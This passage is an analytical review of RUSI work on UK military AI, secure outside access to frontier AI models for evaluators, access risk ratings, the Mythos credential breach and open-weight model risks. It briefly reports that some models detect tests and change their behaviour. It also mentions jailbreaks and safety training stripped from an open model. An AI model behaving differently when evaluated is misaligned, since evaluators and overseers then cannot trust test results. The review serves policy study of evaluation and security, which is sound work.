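Payne thought armed forces were using much less AI than the excitement about it implied. He blamed slow decisions, a preference for proven methods, and the distance between military organisations and technology companies. Britain also has fewer large technology companies than the US or China, computing and energy can be costly, and AI specialists can often find better pay and conditions outside defence. As a result, its armed forces may come to depend on contractors or allies for critical systems, which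 could limit Britain's freedom to act alone.

Payne, Balis and O'Neill, and Kaushal and colleagues all argue that forces will gain little by adding AI to existing structures. Kaushal and colleagues also say that military AI firms may seek margins of up to 25% of costs, far above what defence contracts usually pay, while ministries tend to insist on owning the intellectual property. Payne does not rank the obstacles he identifies, which matters because the remedies conflict. For example, buying American systems would ease the shortage of skills and computing power but increase dependence.

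Payne also wants Britain to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He acknowledges disputes over what would count as AGI, how to build it and when it might arrive, but argues that a country that alone possessed it could upset the balance of power, and that a poorly controlled system could accidentally escalate a conflict. He notes that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 have led many people to expect AGI sooner. He therefore urges defence leaders to engage far more deeply with AGI research, and Britain to build up its own capabilities and help negotiate international safeguards.

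Events since then have supported Payne's sense of urgency. AI agents, whose arrival he called imminent, are now in wide use, and o3 is an old model. In 2022 Balis and O'Neill set AGI aside as still some way off. By June 2026 RUSI was publishing a retiring member of the House of Lords who compared the threat from superintelligent AI to nuclear war. But Payne's advice is too general to act on, because he does not say who should lead the preparation or what the forces should do differently if AGI seemed close.

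### Speed, limits and national control

The government has since moved to adopt military AI faster. Cole and Wilkinson report that its Defence Investment Plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. In August 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed a deal that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and in September he announced an AI and autonomy partnership with the US. Armed forces fight too rarely to collect many real examples for training AI, a shortage that Balis and O'Neill identified. The Ukrainian data could ease this shortage, but may be less useful against an enemy who fights differently from Russia.

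RUSI has a small role in promoting the adoption of new defence technology. On 27 August 2026 it signed a memorandum of understanding with Digital Catapult to explore research, roundtables and events that connect defence policy with the practical use of new technology. AI is one of several technologies involved, and the announcement included no budget or specific projects. Digital Catapult's job is to speed up adoption, so RUSI will have to keep that goal from influencing its own judgement of whether a technology is ready.

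Cole and Wilkinson do not oppose military AI, but they warn that rapid investment could undermine the security it is supposed to provide. They want mandatory testing, openness about how the forces use AI, and a British effort to shape international rules. Besides the school strike, they cite Israel's reported use of the Lavender targeting system in Gaza, though Israel denies the allegations about it, and a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly without human involvement. Some details of these cases remain disputed and none involves British forces, so they are better evidence of how these systems can fail than of how Britain would use them.

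Britain's reliance on American technology is another concern. Some people in Westminster fear that Washington could use a "kill switch" to disable systems that British forces depend on. Ministers have shown some sympathy for more national control. As technology secretary, Liz Kendall called in a speech at RUSI for a "decisive shift" towards British investment and sovereignty in AI.

RUSI authors disagree about how much Britain should attempt. Payne wants it to stay at the forefront of innovation. In *UK National Security Advantage from Disruptive Technologies* (October 2025), Hüsch and Buckley called for narrower priorities and strategic partnerships. They argued that Britain was trying to lead in too many fields without the economic scale of the US or China, and should give up its ambition to be a "global tech superpower". Their approach seems more realistic, given the shortages Payne himself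 describes.

National control would also require hardware. Andreas Urbanski, who has worked at Google and Airbus Defence and Space, argues in the RUSI guest commentary *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence* (2026) that wars between machines will favour whoever can build them by the million. China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, against 32,200 in the US, and it makes at least 90% of the permanent magnets used in drone motors. Factory robots are only a rough guide to weapons production. The magnets are a more direct problem, because a force that could not replace its drones would have little use for British-made software.

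Mandatory testing could coexist with the greater tolerance of failure that Kaushal and colleagues want, because the government could allow failures on a test range and still demand evidence before anyone uses a system to choose targets. It is harder to reconcile with their proposal that operators update AI systems in the field during a war. Each update could change the behaviour that testers had approved, and there might not be time to repeat every test during a battle.

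In 2025 CETaS studied AI assurance in defence and national security, which involves checking that AI systems are safe and perform as intended. According to CSEP, its partner at Imperial College London, the researchers found that organisations widely recognised the need for assurance but varied greatly in how well they did it. The researchers saw certification of assurance providers as a lesson for other industries, but left open how much organisations should rely on their own staff or on outside companies. In-house testers know the mission and already have security clearance, but may feel pressure to approve a system their employer wants. Outside companies could be more independent, but would need access to classified systems.

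## Secure outside access to frontier AI models

Companies that build commercial AI models have to decide how much access to give outside testers. Testers who can only send a model questions may miss some of what it can do. They will learn more if they can examine its internal workings, but they could leak what they see or have their logins stolen. RUSI convened the Secure Access to Frontier AI (SAFA) Taskforce to study these security risks.

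Third-party evaluation means testing by an organisation other than the model's developer. Evaluators check whether a model could help someone build a weapon or automate a cyber-attack, whether it covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend, and whether its safeguards withstand attacks. METR, for example, tests how well AI systems carry out substantial general tasks, and Irregular focuses on cyber security.

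The taskforce's report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), describes a stalemate in which developers restrict access because they fear leaks and theft, so evaluators lack the information they need for a thorough test. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to giving evaluators "sufficient" access but does not define the term. The report does not define it either, but sets out to map the security risks of each kind of access so that developers and evaluators have something specific to debate.

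### Who took part and who paid

The authors held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and also consulted individual experts, 39 people in all. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. The study covers only closed models, whose developers do not release the underlying files, and excludes access by regulators and law enforcement.

Google paid for the project and is the only frontier developer among the members listed on RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce* page, which names one person from Google and one from Google DeepMind. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also took part, as did METR, Irregular and several other organisations that test or audit AI and would benefit from wider access. The report carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily Google's. Like RUSI's earlier workshop study on human-machine teaming, it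 does not show where participants disagreed.

### Three levels of access

The report takes its access levels from Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues' *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), published in January. As the RUSI authors describe them:

- **AL1, or black-box access.** The evaluator can send prompts and read the answers, with only basic documentation.
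- **AL2, or grey-box access.** The evaluator can also see some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and can fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen data.
- **AL3, or white-box access.** The evaluator can see everything, including the training data, the developer's internal documents and the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

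Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance (an invented figure) of giving a particular dangerous answer on each attempt. An evaluator with AL1 access who asked 10,000 times would still have about a 37% chance of never seeing it. With AL2 access, the evaluator could calculate the answer's probability from the model's word probabilities.

Charnock and colleagues thought AL2 was "clearly within reach" for developers and unlikely to pose significant security risks. They found that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. They also counted the time evaluators get as part of access. Under the EU code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

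The RUSI report, by Hurel and colleagues, changes the access levels it borrows from Charnock and colleagues. It moves a model's raw written reasoning and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) from AL1 to AL2, and its levels do not include a minimum time. A developer and an evaluator could therefore agree on "AL1" and expect different things, which is the kind of confusion the report is meant to end.

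### Seven security risks

Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers of outside access into seven categories:

- **Model theft.** Someone obtains a working copy, either by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers.
- **Capability reconstruction.** Someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to make a similar one.
- **Model manipulation.** Someone alters the model itself, which affects everyone who uses it afterwards.
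- **Jailbreak or safety bypass.** Someone gets around the safeguards without changing the model.
- **Accidental exposure.** Sensitive material gets out through human or technical error.
- **Credential compromise.** An intruder uses an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence.** An evaluator's access stays open after the work ends, and someone exploits it.

Any of these could lead to weaponisation, in which someone uses the model to cause real harm. The authors treat weaponisation as a possible outcome, not an eighth category.

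Most of the examples in the report have little to do with evaluators. The closest is Meta's release of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, after which the full model appeared on a public file-sharing network. The report illustrates model manipulation with a criminal chatbot built on an open model, although the study covers only closed models. Its example of access persistence is a folder that a contractor left open online through a misconfiguration, and nobody found any sign of misuse.

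The authors acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents. They argue that the lack of public evidence does not make the risks less relevant, because developers know things that outsiders do not. This is a fair reason to list a risk, but it gives the authors little basis for ranking the risks.

### Reading the Access–Risk Matrix

The report's main tool is a grid with types of access down the side and risks across the top. A "high" rating means the access is a primary means of attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means it meaningfully helps an attacker, and "low" means it helps only indirectly. The report calls these severity ratings, but as defined they measure how useful the access would be to an attacker, not how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do.

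These are some of the ratings, with a dash where the authors thought a risk did not apply:

| Type of access | Model theft | Model manipulation | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading answers | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
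| System settings | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Low | Medium | High | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

The full grid shows four patterns. Every type of access carries some risk, including black-box access. Access that lets someone change a model's internals is the most dangerous. Stolen logins and lingering access make every other threat worse, so developers should manage both in every evaluation. Training data helps attackers rebuild a model, while evaluation data helps them find its weak points.

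The ratings support the second pattern well, because changing a model's internals has four high ratings, more than any other type of access. They fit some of the other conclusions less well. The report says that prompting and evaluation data carry the lowest overall risk, yet each has a high rating and system settings have none. It says that lingering access amplifies threats across every type of access, but marks it as not applicable to three of them. It also marks stolen logins as not applicable to the tools and connections around a model, although an earlier table links the two. The report gives the number of access types as six in the summary, seven in the text and eight in the grid.

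Hurel and colleagues call the ratings "merely indicative rather than conclusive" and want others to revise them. This reasonably answers doubts about any single rating. It is less reassuring about the inconsistencies, because developers are meant to look up in the grid how to answer a request for access.

### From a request to its safeguards

Some models can detect tests and change their behaviour in response. Participants at a RUSI Europe event on the framework in May 2026 worried that this makes tests unreliable, according to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*. They thought evaluators might need to see a model's raw reasoning and internal representations.

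Imagine that a developer hires a testing company to look for this behaviour in a new model. Under the framework, the request would go through these steps:

1. **Access.** The testers ask to read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while working on a prompt. Selected activations count as AL2 and full access to the internals as AL3.
2. **Risk and rating.** Reading a model's internals rates high for model theft and for accidental exposure. The rest of this example follows the theft risk.
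3. **Technical safeguards.** The testers work inside a secure enclave, a protected computing environment, and cannot export the weights. The developer is responsible for this.
4. **Procedures.** The testers get only the access that the evaluation requires. Someone logs and reviews their sessions, and they pass a security screening. The developer and the testing company share responsibility.
5. **Contract.** The testing company agrees to protect the developer's intellectual property and to destroy its data afterwards. This is also a joint responsibility.

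The example shows a weakness in the grid, which has a single row for reading internals at both AL2 and AL3. A tester who sees a few activations gets the same high rating for theft risk as one who can read all the weights. A cautious developer could use this rating to justify the heaviest controls for a fairly modest request, or to refuse it.

The paper is also vague about who is responsible for each safeguard. The authors say they assign each one to developers, evaluators or both, but they assign none to evaluators alone. Almost all the procedures and every contractual measure are "joint", so developers and evaluators would still have to agree on who does what, such as who reads the session logs.

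The table of safeguards also has no entry for model manipulation. It lists one relevant measure, fine-tuning in an isolated environment, under jailbreaks. The authors consider letting testers change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access, but a developer who wanted to allow it would have to piece together the protections from other entries.

### The proposed governance framework

Hurel and colleagues propose three "pillars" for developers, evaluators and policymakers to work on together.

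The first recommendation is for everyone to use the same access levels, whether AL1 to AL3 or an alternative, and to specify which level each kind of evaluation needs. Otherwise the EU, the UK and others may define adequate access differently, and an evaluator working across borders could face contradictory rules.

The second is shared practice in granting, monitoring and ending access. Evaluators would request only the access a test requires, and developers would make it technically difficult to get more. Evaluators would also learn from cyber security specialists, who have decades of experience with stolen logins and forgotten accounts. Evaluators and developers would agree in advance how to report a breach or a dangerous capability.

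The third is a way to learn from experience. Companies would share information about security incidents, and researchers would use it to correct the grid. The paper suggests a possible model, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, through which technology companies coordinate their response to terrorist material.

The third pillar matters most, since it could replace expert opinion with evidence. But it depends on companies disclosing embarrassing incidents, and the paper puts nobody in charge of collecting the reports. It names several forums that could continue the work, including the authors' own taskforce, but doesn't say which should lead or what would happen if a developer declined to take part.

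The report also covers only the risks of granting access in detail, with a grid for what could go wrong but no equivalent for the dangers that evaluators might miss without access. It does warn that restricted access weakens evaluations, and it rejects blanket restrictions. Even so, it would be more useful to a developer looking for reasons to refuse a request than to an evaluator arguing for access. This emphasis suits Google, which receives such requests, but nothing shows that Google sought it.

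### The Mythos breach

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. People in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source and documents it had seen.

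SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that the group used the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor or affected its own systems. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyber-attacks. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026) that the group still had access when Bloomberg published the story.

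If the reports are right, this incident is much better evidence for the taskforce's concerns than most of the examples in its paper, because it involved an evaluator's credentials, a closed model and a group with no right to use it. But it also casts doubt on the ratings. The taskforce rates both credential compromise and weaponisation as medium for someone who can only send prompts, but with a model this good at hacking, an attacker may need nothing more. The grid doesn't account for how capable a model is, so the same access gets the same rating for a mediocre chatbot as for Mythos.

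A second login check does little to stop an insider who is willing to share access, and an expiry date does not help on the first day. The report's proposals to limit each account's permissions, watch for unusual activity and assess an evaluator's security before granting access would have had a better chance of stopping the incident.

### What evaluators may publish

An evaluator with deep access may still be unable to show the public what it found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data but kept the right to redact any of it from the published version. METR could disclose that data had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted data.

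METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions more serious, because another expert might have interpreted the same data differently.

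METR could still disagree with Anthropic under this arrangement, and did. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The SAFA report deals mainly with what evaluators may see and how they should protect it. Its contractual safeguards include responsible disclosure agreements and legal protection for good-faith research, but it does not propose a minimum that evaluators must be free to publish. METR's right to say when redactions mattered would be a sensible addition, because readers would know how much they are taking on trust without any secrets being revealed.

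### Access for governments and defenders

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic suspended access for all customers to avoid difficulties in complying. Ten days earlier, the White House had issued an executive order that set up a voluntary government preview of certain models before anyone else could use them.

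Hurel responded that month in a RUSI commentary, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. She argued that people debating access were mixing up three groups that want it for different reasons. Governments want to assess a model, often before its release. Independent evaluators want to test its safety and security on the public's behalf. Defenders, such as the companies that received Mythos Preview, want to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

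The distinction is useful because the groups need different things. A bank looking for security flaws in its software needs a capable model but doesn't need to see its training data, while an evaluator may need to see the model's internals but not the right to use it commercially. Hurel pointed out that labels such as "trusted partner" do not specify any level of access, and called them political designations used in place of technical ones.

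She did not object to governments having access. The EU can also demand access, but under published legal powers, whereas the American preview depends on a classified threshold. She applied the taskforce's security principles to the preview and asked whether its 30 days were the minimum a review needed or "simply the period that proved negotiable". She conceded that standards bodies move slowly, and suggested that companies and governments agree on basic disclosure rules first and leave formal standards for later. It is less clear why Washington would accept shared rules that limited its discretion.

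### Open-weight models

Hurel also warned that the argument over closed models was drawing attention away from open-weight ones, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The SAFA report does not cover open-weight models, and its safeguards would be of little use for them because nobody can revoke access to weights that people have already downloaded.

In RUSI's September 2026 paper *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, George Balston, who sat on the taskforce for the AI auditing institute AVERI, argued that the UK should clarify how its investigatory powers apply to criminal use of open-weight models. He wanted the police to have guidance, technical skills and working relationships in place before such use became routine.

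Safeguards on an open-weight model are easy to remove. Balston cited researchers who stripped the safety training from a small Meta model in about five minutes, for less than a dollar. Companies that host open models for paying customers can add filters to catch dangerous requests, but he found no published commitment from five prominent hosts to filter everything. Some may do more in practice than they publicly promise.

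If a company hosts the model, police can at least approach that company, which may hold records. A gang that runs a model on its own machines depends much less on outsiders. Balston estimated that renting enough computing power for a leading open model would cost £31,000 to £34,000 a month, which is too much for most petty criminals but affordable for a large fraud operation.

Balston acknowledged that most documented criminal use of AI had so far involved closed models, so his argument depends on a forecast. But clarifying the law would do little harm if he is wrong. If he is right and the government waits, the police may have to work out their powers during a serious case, with no developer able to switch the model off.
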